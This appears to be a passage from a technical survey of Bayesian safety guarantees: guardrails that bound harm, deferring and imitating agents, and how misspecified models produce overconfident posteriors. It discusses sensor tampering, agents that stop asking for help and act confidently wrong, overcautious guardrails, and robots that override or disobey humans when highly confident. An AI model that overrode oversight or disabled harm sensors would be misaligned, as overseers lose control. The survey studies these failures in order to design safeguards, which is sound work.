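This setting makes the imitator cautious. In one run, after 1,000 steps, the leading model assigned a probability of 0.22 to one recommendation for the second client. The imitator used 0.11 because the top set still included another model with about one four-millionth of the leading model's weight.

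The theoretical bound on deferral is far looser than this performance. With a uniform prior, $w$ is 1/531,441, so the true model leaves the top set with probability at most about five in a billion. But the bound on the sum of cubed deferral probabilities is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. Always deferring would make that sum only 32,768, so the bound is uninformative for any run of realistic length.

The limit on unlikely events is no better, because for a run of this length it drops below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability less than $e^{-6 \times 10^{19}}$. Every history that can occur in this toy world has a probability above $e^{-240{,}000}$, so the theorem covers only what the demonstrator would never do, such as sending a client who always gets a Michelin-starred restaurant to one without a star.

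The bound is so loose because $\alpha$ must be smaller than $w$, which makes the bound grow at least as fast as $1/w^4$. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and do not know whether a better rate is possible. Like Cohen and Hutter, they suggest an initial period of watching, which would help a lot if most rival models soon made predictions that differed from the truth's. It would help little if each rival differed from the truth at only one step, each at a different time, because the data would eliminate only one rival per step. They give no general advice on estimating $w$, which a designer needs to choose $\alpha$.

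The experiment therefore suggests that the imitator can be much more efficient than its guarantee implies, at least when the assumption holds exactly. Cohen and colleagues concede that it often won't. For that case, they consider it plausible, but do not prove, that the imitator would rarely cause a certain bad event if the best approximation in the class would rarely cause it.

### A guardrail for another system's actions

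Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the same kind of top set in a guardrail, a program that accepts or rejects each action another system proposes. An earlier preprint explains the idea with a committee of experts whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. The committee's highest estimate of harm can't be below the correct estimate, whereas a majority vote could overrule that member's warning. Real theories don't fit the evidence equally well, so the guardrail uses only those with enough posterior weight.

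If $\alpha < \delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds at every time and for every proposed action:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{\tau \,\in\, \text{top set}} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau).$$

The guardrail rejects the action if the right-hand side exceeds a threshold $C$. Once we know that the true theory stays in the top set, the proof takes one line, because the maximum over a set is at least as large as the value for any member. With $w = 0.001$ and a tolerated failure probability of 1%, $\alpha$ must be below one in 100,000.

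The paper also proves two bounds that use the product of a theory's posterior weight and the harm probability it predicts. For independent draws from a fixed distribution, the theory with the largest product eventually predicts a probability of harm at least as high as the true one, but the proof doesn't bound how long this takes. For other data, the largest product divided by $\delta w$ is an upper bound on the true probability. This upper bound is often too large to be useful. In the example above, a theory with 1% of the posterior that predicts a 1% chance of harm makes the bound at least 10.

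All three results require the true theory to have positive prior weight. The published version adds a passage on the theories closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence when the true theory is missing, and an appendix that uses a coin example to show that the posterior may then never converge. Neither addition extends the harm bounds to that case.

Bengio's summary of the work, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, describes the requirement as "a sufficiently broad prior". Because a broader prior tends to lower $w$, the designer also has to lower $\alpha$. A lower $\alpha$ lets more theories into the top set, and any one of them can block an action.

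The guardrail can also help against tampering with the records of harm. Suppose one theory predicts harm itself and another predicts what a sensor will record as harm. While the sensor works, the two make the same predictions about the data, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. If someone disables the sensor, the data will favor the theory about recordings, but until then both theories are in the top set with a probability that approaches 1 as $\alpha$ goes to zero. If the first theory counts disabling the sensor as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt. As with Cohen and Hutter's switch to zero reward, the class has to include a theory that differs from another only about something that hasn't happened yet.

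### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. Each episode has ten arms. Every arm has a random string of ten bits that the agent can see, and the environment has a hidden string of ten random bits. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where its string and the hidden one both have a 1. Each reward the agent receives is the arm's average plus normally distributed noise with a variance of 1.

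If a reward exceeds a set threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is about equal to the best arm's expected reward, so the arms with the highest expected rewards are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a business whose profits conflict with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the agent chooses arms at random, favoring those with higher expected rewards.

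They compared four ways to estimate the probability of harm, running 10,000 episodes for each guardrail at several values of the threshold $C$:

- The "cheating" guardrail knows the hidden string and uses the true probability.
- The posterior predictive guardrail averages the probability over all theories, weighted by the posterior.
- The top-set guardrail uses the highest probability in the top set.
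- The product guardrail uses the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, although the bandit's data violate the assumptions behind that bound.

With a low enough $C$, the cheating guardrail almost eliminated explosions. At $C = 0.1$, explosions were common even with perfect knowledge, since a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of one. The posterior predictive guardrail also prevented explosions at low $C$, but at higher values it allowed many and generally earned less reward than the cheating guardrail.

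When $\alpha$ was near 1, the top-set guardrail rejected few actions and the bandit often exploded. When $\alpha$ was near 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward, even when $C$ was high. At intermediate values, it behaved much like the posterior predictive guardrail, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The product guardrail was about as cautious as the top-set guardrail with a low $\alpha$. The experiment therefore doesn't show that looking for the most cautious plausible theory gives a better trade-off between reward and explosions than simple averaging.

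In a separate test, the agent chose arms uniformly, with no rejections and no explosions. The theorem guarantees that the top-set estimate is at least the true probability of harm in a share $1 - 1024\alpha$ of cases, which guarantees nothing once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001. For larger values of $\alpha$, the actual share was well above the guaranteed one. But for arms with a true harm probability of one half, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low. The high overall share came from the less dangerous arms, so a designer who used it to choose $\alpha$ would lose protection against the most dangerous ones.

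The bandit test provides no evidence about misspecification, because the agent's class contains all 1,024 possible hidden strings. The test is also more favorable than realizability alone requires, since the environment draws the true string from the same uniform distribution that the agent uses as its prior. Over many episodes, harms to which the posterior gives a 5% chance therefore happen 5% of the time, which particularly helps the posterior predictive guardrail. Noise with a larger variance than the agent assumes would put the truth outside the class.

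### Learning from an adviser who avoids traps

An agent that only imitates can't aim to outperform its demonstrator, and a guardrail doesn't choose actions. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proves that an agent can approach the best possible performance with occasional help from an adviser who may be far from optimal.

Permanent mistakes are the difficulty here too. Suppose a plant has two valves. Opening one gives a reward at every step, and opening the other ruins the plant forever. If the agent doesn't know which valve is which, no algorithm can do well in both possible arrangements. Kosoy calls a state like the ruined plant a trap.

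The agent has $N$ hypotheses with equal prior weight, one of which must be true. Each describes both the environment and the adviser's policy. The environments have finitely many states, which the agent can observe. Under each hypothesis, the adviser never takes an action that reduces the best achievable long-run value, and in every state it takes an optimal action with probability greater than some $\varepsilon$. An adviser can meet these conditions and still be quite poor. In a bandit with no traps, for example, a person who picks arms at random meets them if $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

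At the start of each interval, the agent samples a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the policy that is optimal under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take that action in the current state. If so, it lets the adviser act instead. It also discards every hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$.

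The check resembles the imitator's rule, except that Kosoy's agent tests only whether the lowest probability is zero. If the agent hasn't discarded the true hypothesis, any action that passes the check is one the real adviser might take, so it doesn't lead into a trap. The probability of discarding the true hypothesis is at most $\eta(N-1)$, or about 1% with 100 hypotheses and $\eta = 0.0001$.

Delegation becomes rare because the agent learns from each instance. It delegates when its hypotheses disagree about what the adviser might do, so the adviser's choice gives it expected information of at least order $\eta\varepsilon$. The agent can gain at most $\ln N$ units of information in total, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order $\ln N/(\eta\varepsilon)$.

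With suitable settings, the bound on regret (the shortfall from the best possible value, on a scale from 0 to 1) shrinks like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, while the limit on delegations grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the regret bound falls by a factor of ten and the limit on delegations rises by the same factor. Both bounds also grow at least like $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses, so ten times as many hypotheses makes them more than 30 times larger. Adding hypotheses to make realizability more plausible therefore weakens the guarantees here too.

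In the plant, suppose the agent considers two hypotheses: the left valve is safe and the adviser always opens it, or the right valve is safe and the adviser always opens that one. If one of them is true, a single delegation shows which. But if the left valve is safe only on weekdays, and the adviser knows this, neither hypothesis is true. The agent may see the adviser open the left valve on a Monday, rule out the second hypothesis, and open the left valve without delegating on a Sunday, when it is unsafe.

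Kosoy's algorithm also lets the agent do anything if the data contradict every remaining hypothesis, since Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero. The proof still holds because this never happens unless the agent has discarded the true hypothesis. With a misspecified class, it could happen at any time, although the misspecification won't necessarily be detected this way.

### The Mentee agent

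Cohen, Catt and Hutter drop the restriction to finitely many states in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). They first prove that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment has to keep trying everything. Unless it can obtain near-perfect rewards, such an agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which they regard as a severe loss of ability.

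Their alternative, Mentee, lets a mentor do the exploring. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions and their results. They assume that the environment is computable and that the mentor's policy is in the agent's class. The prior has finite entropy, so the agent has only a finite amount to learn. The probability of deferring therefore goes to zero, and the value of Mentee's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's.

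This guarantee covers performance, not safety. When Mentee acts for itself, it maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs, and Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge that a poor generalization could lead it to destruction.

Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred in 6.7% of steps on average and earned more reward than the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves. Its model class covered every combination of cell contents, and its $15^{100}$ mentor-models included every rule for moving at random among a fixed set of permitted directions in each cell. The experimenters had therefore made sure that the true environment and the mentor's true policy were among the models, as with the truth in the bandit and travel agency examples.

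### Is checking the assumption as hard as ensuring safety?

A 2026 forum note, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, objects that relying on the harm bound requires establishing that the class contains a theory that describes the world correctly wherever harm is at stake. For a system with open-ended uses, the note argues, this amounts to checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to address. The argument also applies to the imitator and to Kosoy's agent.

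Part of this is clearly right. As the first section explained, data cannot verify realizability in general, so a designer has to argue for it on other grounds. The bound also has no weaker version for a class that contains only an approximation of the truth. The note still calls its point "not a refutation" and describes the mathematical gap as tractable in principle. It also mentions existing partial results on Bayesian inference with misspecified models.

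The best reply to the charge of circularity is that a designer can know that a class contains the truth without knowing which member is true. In the exploding bandit, the designer knows that the hidden string is one of 1,024, but not which arms are dangerous in a given episode. The guardrail infers that from the data, and the theorem limits how often it will be wrong. The argument is therefore not logically circular, because its premise is much weaker than its conclusion.

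The objection is stronger when nobody can list the possibilities. If engineers write a hundred theories of how a city's traffic works, they have little reason to believe that one of them is exactly right, and finding out would take most of the knowledge that would make the guardrail unnecessary. A designer can avoid checking individual theories by choosing a class so large that a general principle implies it contains the truth. Cohen and colleagues give the example of all programs that compute a policy, with shorter programs getting more weight. Realizability then means that the demonstrator's behavior is computable. This removes most of the circularity, but the truth may get extremely little weight, and the bounds get worse as that weight shrinks.

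The harm bound also doesn't quite require the class to contain a true theory. Its proof uses the probabilities of the observations to show that the true theory stays in the top set, and uses the probabilities of harm only in the final comparison. If harm isn't among the observations, the class would only need to contain a theory that predicts the observations exactly and never underestimates the probability of harm. A designer unsure about what counts as harm could therefore overestimate its probability without losing the guarantee.

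Bengio and colleagues list a more ambitious solution among their open problems. They suggest bounds based on partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong, which might avoid the need for a single theory that is right about everything. Until someone proves such a bound, the objection holds for most classes that a practical system could search. The theorems describe what would happen if such a class included the truth, but they give little reason to think that it does.

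## Why Bayesian learners become overconfident when every model is wrong

The safety proofs so far mostly rely on the true hypothesis keeping enough posterior weight. If the model class omits the truth, the total weight is still 1, so the wrong models share all of it. When the observations are independent draws from one distribution and some technical conditions hold, nearly all the weight ends up on the model with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. That model may still be a poor approximation, but the agent can become as certain of it as it would have been of the truth.

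### The least bad model wins

Each observation $x$ changes the log of the posterior odds between two models by $\ln(\nu_1(x)/\nu_2(x))$. Over many independent observations from the true process $\mu$, the average change approaches

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu \ln\frac{\nu_1(x)}{\nu_2(x)} = D(\mu\,\|\,\nu_2) - D(\mu\,\|\,\nu_1),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The log-odds therefore grow in proportion to the amount of data, in favor of the closer model.

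Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and an agent has two models that put the probability of heads at 0.5 and 0.9. The KL divergences from the true distribution to the models are 0.082 and 0.154 nats per toss, so the log-odds in favor of the first model grow by 0.071 per toss on average. After a thousand tosses they average 71, which corresponds to odds of about $10^{31}$ to 1. The agent is then practically certain that the coin is fair. Its first forecast gave heads the correct probability of 0.7, so learning made its forecasts worse.

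Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions a misspecified learner's posterior eventually concentrates on a fixed set of parameter values. If the set contains more than one value, the posterior may never settle on any distribution over them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates near the best approximating models in classes that finitely many parameters cannot describe.

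For a finite class, the averaging argument above is nearly the whole proof. An infinite class needs more, because at any point some bad model may fit the data so far by luck. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples where the usual condition, enough prior weight near the best model, must be combined with others. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) found that concentration can fail even in ordinary regression when the noise model is wrong.

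Even a concentrated posterior only compares the models with each other. If every model in the class had given the data a million times less probability, the posterior would be the same. A model can get a high posterior probability because the alternatives are worse, as Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026) point out in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*. They fitted mixtures of normal distributions, with an unknown number of components, to the velocities of galaxies in the Shapley supercluster. As they increased the sample from 40 galaxies to 4,000, the posterior shifted toward more components but gave no indication of how close these mixtures were to the real distribution.

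Estimating each model's average log loss directly gives its divergence from the true process only up to an unknown constant, the average log loss that the true process itself would incur. We can therefore estimate how much closer one model is to the true process than another, but not how far either is from it.

### What Bayes' rule minimizes

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, explain the overconfidence by a known way of rewriting Bayes' rule. After $n$ observations, the posterior is the set of weights $Q$ that minimizes

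$$\sum_\nu Q(\nu)\,\Big[-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ln \nu(x_i)\Big] + \frac{D(Q\,\|\,\text{prior})}{n}.$$

The second term penalizes departures from the prior and vanishes as $n$ grows, leaving a weighted average of the models' separate losses. This average is smallest when all the weight is on the model with the lowest loss. In the example of the 70% coin, equal weights give an average divergence of 0.118, whereas putting all the weight on the fair-coin model gives 0.082. Averaging the two models' forecasts equally gives a forecast with zero divergence, but the formula doesn't include that forecast's loss.

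McLatchie and colleagues propose minimizing the loss of the averaged forecast instead. After enough tosses of the 70% coin, their posterior would settle near equal weights. They consider this closer to how scientists think about a theory they know is imperfect. The Standard Model of particle physics, for example, does not correctly predict the magnetic moment of the muon, and more measurements of the same discrepancy wouldn't make physicists more certain of the best-fitting version of the theory.

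Their posterior has no simple rule for adding one observation at a time, which is inconvenient for an agent that learns as it acts. It can still become certain of a wrong model. If the coin landed heads 95% of the time, 0.9 would be closer to the true rate than any other average of 0.5 and 0.9, so the 0.9 model would get all the weight.

### A fair coin and two biased models

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* gives an example in which two models are equally wrong. A coin is fair, but an agent assigns a prior weight of one half to a model in which the probability of heads is 0.6, and one half to a model in which it is 0.4. The class also contains the fair-coin model, but with a prior weight of zero.

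Each head raises the log-odds of the 0.6 model by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$, and each tail lowers them by the same amount, so the log-odds equal 0.405 times the number of heads minus the number of tails. Because the coin is fair, they follow a random walk with no tendency to go up or down.

The walk still spreads out. After 1,000 flips, the standard deviation of the lead is about 32, and that of the log-odds is about 13. A posterior weight of 95% requires log-odds of $\ln 19 = 2.94$, so a lead of 8 is enough. Both models are below 95% only if the number of heads is between 497 and 503, which has a probability of about 18%. In the other 82% of cases, the agent is more than 95% sure of one of two equally wrong models. After a million flips, this is true in 99.4% of cases.

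If 504 of 1,000 flips land heads, the agent gives the 0.6 model a weight of 96%. That model predicts 600 heads with a standard deviation of 15, so the result is six standard deviations below its prediction. It still gets most of the weight because the other model predicts 400 heads, which is slightly further from the result.

The agent's opinion also never settles. If heads lead by 8, the probability that tails lead by 8 before heads lead by $M$ is $(M-8)/(M+8)$. This is 98.4% for $M = 1{,}000$ and approaches 1 as $M$ grows, so tails will eventually lead by 8 with probability 1. By the same argument, heads will then lead by 8 again, so the agent switches between 96% confidence in one model and 96% confidence in the other infinitely often. Each model's weight also keeps coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

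These reversals become rarer with time. On average, the lead changes about 12 times in the first thousand flips but only about 400 times in the first million. Someone who watched the agent during a long stretch without a reversal could easily think its confidence reflected knowledge.

### Spurious certainty about evolutionary trees

Biologists use Bayesian methods to infer evolutionary trees from DNA. The posterior probability of a branch is so often 100% that they commonly report it only when it is lower. Some of this certainty must be spurious, because different models of how DNA evolves can strongly support conflicting trees from the same data. Yang and Zhu (2018) argue in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* that the cause may be the same as in the coin example.

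When two models are equally close to the truth but their best-fitting versions make different predictions, the posterior goes to 100% for one or the other as the amount of data grows, as it does with the coin. If the best-fitting versions make the same predictions, the posterior usually varies at random from one dataset to the next, even with a large amount of data. For example, suppose a balance has no bias, and one model assumes an upward bias of unknown size while the other assumes a downward one. The best version of each has a bias of zero. If both models assume the right amount of noise, the posterior probability of an upward bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If they assume too little noise, it tends to be near 0 or 1.

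Yang and Zhu then simulated DNA from four species. In one simulation, all four lineages met at a single point, so none of the three possible branching trees was correct or better than the others. Some DNA positions evolved faster than others, but the analysis assumed a single rate. This error gave the best-fitting version of each tree a short internal branch that didn't exist, so the three trees were distinct but equally wrong models. With long sequences, one tree, determined by chance, got nearly all the posterior probability.

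In another simulation, the data came from one of the branching trees, whose internal branch was a hundred times shorter than the others. The analysis again assumed a single rate. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulated datasets in which the posterior was badly wrong.

| DNA positions | True tree below 1% | A wrong tree above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
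| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

With enough data, the learner settles on the true tree because it is less wrong than the others. But increasing the data from 1,000 positions to 10,000 made confident errors about four times as common.

The simulations show that a wrong model of evolution is enough to produce spurious certainty, but they don't show that it is the main cause in real data. A rival explanation is that DNA positions influence each other, so the data contain less information than the analysis assumes. Yang and Zhu reply that this dependence should make the problem worse in protein-coding genes than in noncoding DNA, but noncoding DNA gives the more extreme posteriors.

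One could also blame the user for leaving out the true model. Giving some prior weight to a tree in which all the lineages meet at one point solves the first problem, just as giving weight to the fair-coin model would solve the coin example. But such a tree may be biologically implausible, and the result then depends heavily on its weight.

### When the best model can stand in for the truth

A Bayesian learner can also become confident in the worse of two models of a coin. Yang and Zhu consider a fair coin and models with heads probabilities of 0.42 and 0.6. The first model is closer to the truth, and the posterior eventually concentrates on it. But after 1,000 flips, the second model has more than 99% of the posterior in 14.8% of cases. The chance that it has that much stays above 1% for all sample sizes from 36 to 11,611.

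The problem doesn't occur with models of 0.4 and 0.42, which are wrong in the same direction. The supermartingale argument from the first section explains why. With a fair coin, each flip multiplies the likelihood ratio of the 0.4 model to the 0.42 model by 0.993 on average. The ratio is therefore a supermartingale, and the 0.4 model, which is the worse of the two, has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever holding 99% of the posterior. For the 0.6 model against the 0.42 model, the average factor is 1.06, so this limit doesn't apply.

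With independent data, the best approximating model can take the place of the truth in this argument if no weighted average of the models is closer to the truth. Mixing a small share $\varepsilon$ of a rival into the best model changes its divergence from the truth by about $\varepsilon(1-r)$, where $r$ is the expected likelihood ratio of the rival to the best model for one observation. If no mixture is closer, this change can't be negative, so $r$ is at most 1. For example, if the truth is 0.5, the condition holds for models of 0.4 and 0.42, since no average of them is closer than 0.42, but it fails for 0.42 and 0.6, since a weighted average of them can equal 0.5.

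The condition always holds for a convex class, which contains every weighted average of its members. *Bernstein–von Mises Theorem and Misspecified Models* (Bochkina, 2022) notes that convexity also affects whether the posterior concentrates on the best approximating model. A finite class of two or more different models is never convex, so a designer who lists a hundred theories can't rely on convexity.

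### Intervals with the wrong width

When a model has a continuous parameter, such as a mean, a Bayesian can report an interval that contains 95% of the posterior probability. If the model is smooth and includes the truth, this interval also covers the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments, given enough data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that such intervals generally don't have this coverage when the model is misspecified.

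Let $\theta^*$ be the parameter of the best approximating model, and let $\ell(\theta)$ be the log of the probability density that the model with parameter $\theta$ gives to one observation. Define

$$H = -\mathbb{E}\,[\ell''(\theta^*)], \qquad J = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell'(\theta^*)^2],$$

with both averages taken under the true process. With $n$ independent observations, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centered on the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter that fits the data best. Its variance is $H^{-1}/n$. Across repeated experiments, however, the estimate varies around $\theta^*$ with variance

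$$\frac{H^{-1} J H^{-1}}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the sandwich variance because, with several parameters, $J$ and $H$ are matrices and $J$ is between two copies of $H^{-1}$. If the model is correct, $J = H$ and the two variances are equal. Otherwise, the posterior can be too narrow or too wide.

In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, every model assumes normally distributed data with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, but the true variance is $\sigma^2$, so $H = 1$ and $J = \sigma^2$. If the true standard deviation is 3, the agent's 95% interval covers the true mean only 49% of the time. If it is 0.5, the interval covers the mean more than 99.9% of the time. More data doesn't change these numbers, because the interval's width and the error of the estimate shrink at the same rate. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) contrasts this with the effect of a bad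 prior, which fades as data accumulate.

Correcting the width is useful in this example because $\theta^*$ is the true mean. In other cases $\theta^*$ may not correspond to anything real. For example, a 95% interval for the length of the nonexistent branch in Yang and Zhu's first simulation would be misleading if it excluded zero, however wide it was.

Other recent work finds similar errors in more complicated settings. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (2026) studies methods that derive a posterior from a rule for predicting future data. In 500 simulations, a wrong rule led to overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on the direction of the error. Overconfidence can also vary within a single problem. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) tries to map seismic velocities using a model with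 the wrong sensor positions. The ordinary posterior was overconfident near the sensors, but in the central region it was less certain than a predictively oriented posterior.

### Which errors more data can reveal

A model class can be wrong about the noise in the data or the structure behind the data, or it can omit a possibility that hasn't yet occurred. More data can reveal some of these errors more easily than others.

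A wrong assumption about noise is the easiest modeling error to find. If a thermometer's readings vary three times as much as every model assumes, comparing the actual spread of a few dozen readings with the predicted spread will make this obvious. The posterior over the mean still gets narrower, because updating it doesn't involve that comparison.

When a model's structure is wrong, no setting of its parameters reproduces the pattern in the data, as when an analysis assumes one rate of evolution and there are many. More data can reveal this too, if they come from conditions where the pattern appears. The 504 heads in 1,000 flips are strong evidence against both biased models. Subtler patterns may need far more data, and sometimes no realistic sample is large enough, as in the first section's example of randomly fixed labels.

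More data of the same kind can't reveal a missing possibility. As long as the hot valve in the chemical plant stays closed, a model class that omits the accident can still fit the data perfectly. Only opening the valve or knowledge from elsewhere would reveal the omission. If the accident instead has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each day, there is a 90% chance that a record of 1,000 days won't include it.

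Even when the true hypothesis is in the class, it can't regain lost weight if later data don't distinguish it from the alternatives. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* describes two theories that disagree only about the first observation. Suppose they start with equal weight, and the true theory gives the outcome that occurs a probability of 1% while the other gives it 100%. The true theory's weight drops to about 1% and stays there.

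A Bayesian agent can also keep neglecting a hazard after it has occurred, because the posterior favors the model with the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, and this divergence weights errors about an event by how often the event happens. Suppose a routine event happens on 70% of days, and a disaster happens independently with a probability of one in 10,000 per day. Model A has the routine event exactly right but gives the disaster a probability of one in a billion. Model B has the disaster exactly right but puts the routine event at 75%. The divergence is about 0.0011 per day for A and 0.0064 for B, so the posterior concentrates on A. Each disaster moves the log-odds toward B by 11.5, but the 10,000 days that pass on average between disasters move them toward A by about 65. After dozens of disasters, the agent would be almost certain of A and would still treat disasters as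 practically impossible.

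## What a deferring agent does when the true environment is missing

A deferring agent without the true model can stop asking for help in situations where it is wrong. This can happen if the agent asks only when its plausible models disagree or predict harm, if data shrink the set of plausible models, and if the wrong models that remain can agree with each other. The agent can then act without asking when all its remaining models make the same wrong prediction. None of these three conditions holds in every case.

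### When the argument applies

Most of the agents described so far, including Kosoy's agent and the imitator of Cohen and colleagues, ask only when their models give them a reason to. The Golden Handcuffs agent also hands control to mentors at random times, and it does so less and less often but never stops. It therefore keeps seeing what mentors do even after its models agree, but this helps only if some model in its class can use the evidence.

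Data usually shrink the set, since with independent observations the posterior tends to concentrate on the best approximating model. The set doesn't shrink if the models make the same predictions about everything the agent sees. If two wrong models are equally close to the truth, the set doesn't shrink permanently, because the posterior keeps swinging between them.

An imitator can't rely on such swings because it learns about the demonstrator only when it asks. Suppose a demonstrator turns left half the time, and the imitator's two models put the probability at 0.4 and 0.6, with equal priors. While both are in the top set, the imitator asks on 20% of steps. With $\alpha = 0.01$, one model drops out as soon as the imitator has seen 12 more turns in one direction than in the other, which takes 144 queries on average, or about 720 steps. Only one model is then left, so there is no disagreement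 to trigger a query, and the imitator never gets the data that could bring the other model back. With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the value in the travel agency experiment, dropping a model takes 6,400 queries and 32,000 steps on average, but it still happens with probability 1.

There can be no disagreement if only one model remains, but if several remain, a designer can choose the prior so that they disagree. In the Golden Handcuffs prior, for example, until a dangerous event happens, each program and its twins continue to make different predictions about what it would lead to.

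### When wrong models do harm

Wrong models are harmless if they predict the relevant consequences well enough. Suppose a machine has a constant fault rate of 1.4% per use, and a guardrail's models put the rate at 1% and 2%. In the long run the posterior favors the 1% model, so the guardrail slightly underestimates the fault rate. But if it permits any use with a fault probability of up to 5%, it makes the same decisions as it would with the true model.

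If the models keep disagreeing, the agent asks or refuses too often. The disagreement can last forever when caution rules out the actions whose results would settle it. Suppose one model implies that running the machine in reverse is harmless, and another implies that it would wreck the motor. The guardrail refuses every proposal to run the machine in reverse, so no data ever shows which model is right. This can happen even when the true environment is in the model class. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* lists overcaution among its open problems, because some simple theories may wrongly predict harm and still fit any amount of data. It suggests that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behavior.

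The danger arises when the agent's models agree on a false prediction that changes a decision. In the example of the left and right turns, the imitator goes from asking too often to being confidently wrong, even though the demonstrator has not changed.

### A machine that wears out

Suppose the same guardrail gives equal prior weight to its 1% and 2% models. This time the true fault rate is 1% for the first 500 uses, after which a part wears out and the rate jumps to 50%. After 5 faults in 500 uses, the likelihood ratio of the 1% model to the 2% model is

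$$\left(\frac{0.01}{0.02}\right)^{5}\left(\frac{0.99}{0.98}\right)^{495} \approx 4.76,$$

so the 1% model has about 83% of the posterior. The guardrail reports a risk of at most 2% and permits use 501, which is as likely as not to cause a fault.

Lowering $\alpha$ to make the guardrail more pessimistic can't help, because both models are already in the top set and the guardrail already uses the worst prediction in its class. A threshold below 2% would block use 501, but it would also have blocked the first use.

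More faults don't correct the guardrail either. After 10 faults in 20 more uses, the 2% model has more than 99% of the posterior, and the guardrail still reports 2% even though half the uses fail. A separate test of the models against the data would quickly show this mismatch.

Suppose the designer adds a third model, in which the fault rate is 1% for 500 uses and 50% afterward, with a prior weight of 0.1%. The class now contains the true model. For 500 uses the new model makes the same predictions as the 1% model, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed, and the new model ends up with about 0.17% of the posterior. If $\alpha$ is 0.001 or less, the new model is in the top set, so the guardrail reports a risk of 50% and blocks use 501. A guardrail that averaged over the models would report about 1.3% and permit it. Using the most cautious plausible theory therefore changes the outcome here,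 although it did not clearly improve on averaging in the exploding bandit.

This solution requires the designer to know about the 500 uses. A designer who only suspects that the machine will eventually wear out might spread 10% of the prior over many switching models, giving a share $1/(t(t+1))$ of that 10% to the model in which use $t$ is the first bad one. After 500 uses, the model in which use 501 is the first bad one has less than a millionth of the posterior. An $\alpha$ low enough to include it would have blocked every earlier use as well, because at each one, the model in which that use is the first bad one had even more weight.

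Knowledge about the part greatly improves the trade-off. If tests show that the part always lasts at least 450 uses, the designer can leave out the earlier switches. The guardrail can then permit 450 uses and block the next one.

### Deferring because of uncertainty about preferences

Some agents defer because they are unsure what people want. They have hypotheses about human preferences and treat a person's orders as data. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell consider a robot that can take an action, switch itself off, or let a human choose between the two.

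In a simple version, the action is worth either 1 or −1 to the human, switching off is worth 0, and the robot gives probability $p$, at least one half, to the action being good. Acting at once has an expected value of $2p - 1$. If the human decides, and makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, the expected value is $p - e$. The robot should therefore let the human decide if

$$e < 1 - p,$$

which means that the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A robot that is 70% sure defers to anyone who errs less than 30% of the time. A robot that is 99.9% sure overrides anyone who errs more than once in a thousand choices, whether or not its confidence is justified. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves, for several models of imperfect human rationality, that the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

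*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns about a human's preferences from a series of orders. In each round the human orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, such as the strength and temperature of a coffee. Only the human knows the weights. The human orders each action with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, so a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes.

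A robot that learns the reward weights by Bayes' rule and maximizes expected reward provably does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. If the human makes mistakes, the learning robot does better, but only by sometimes disobeying. The proof depends on the robot having the right prior and the right model of the human.

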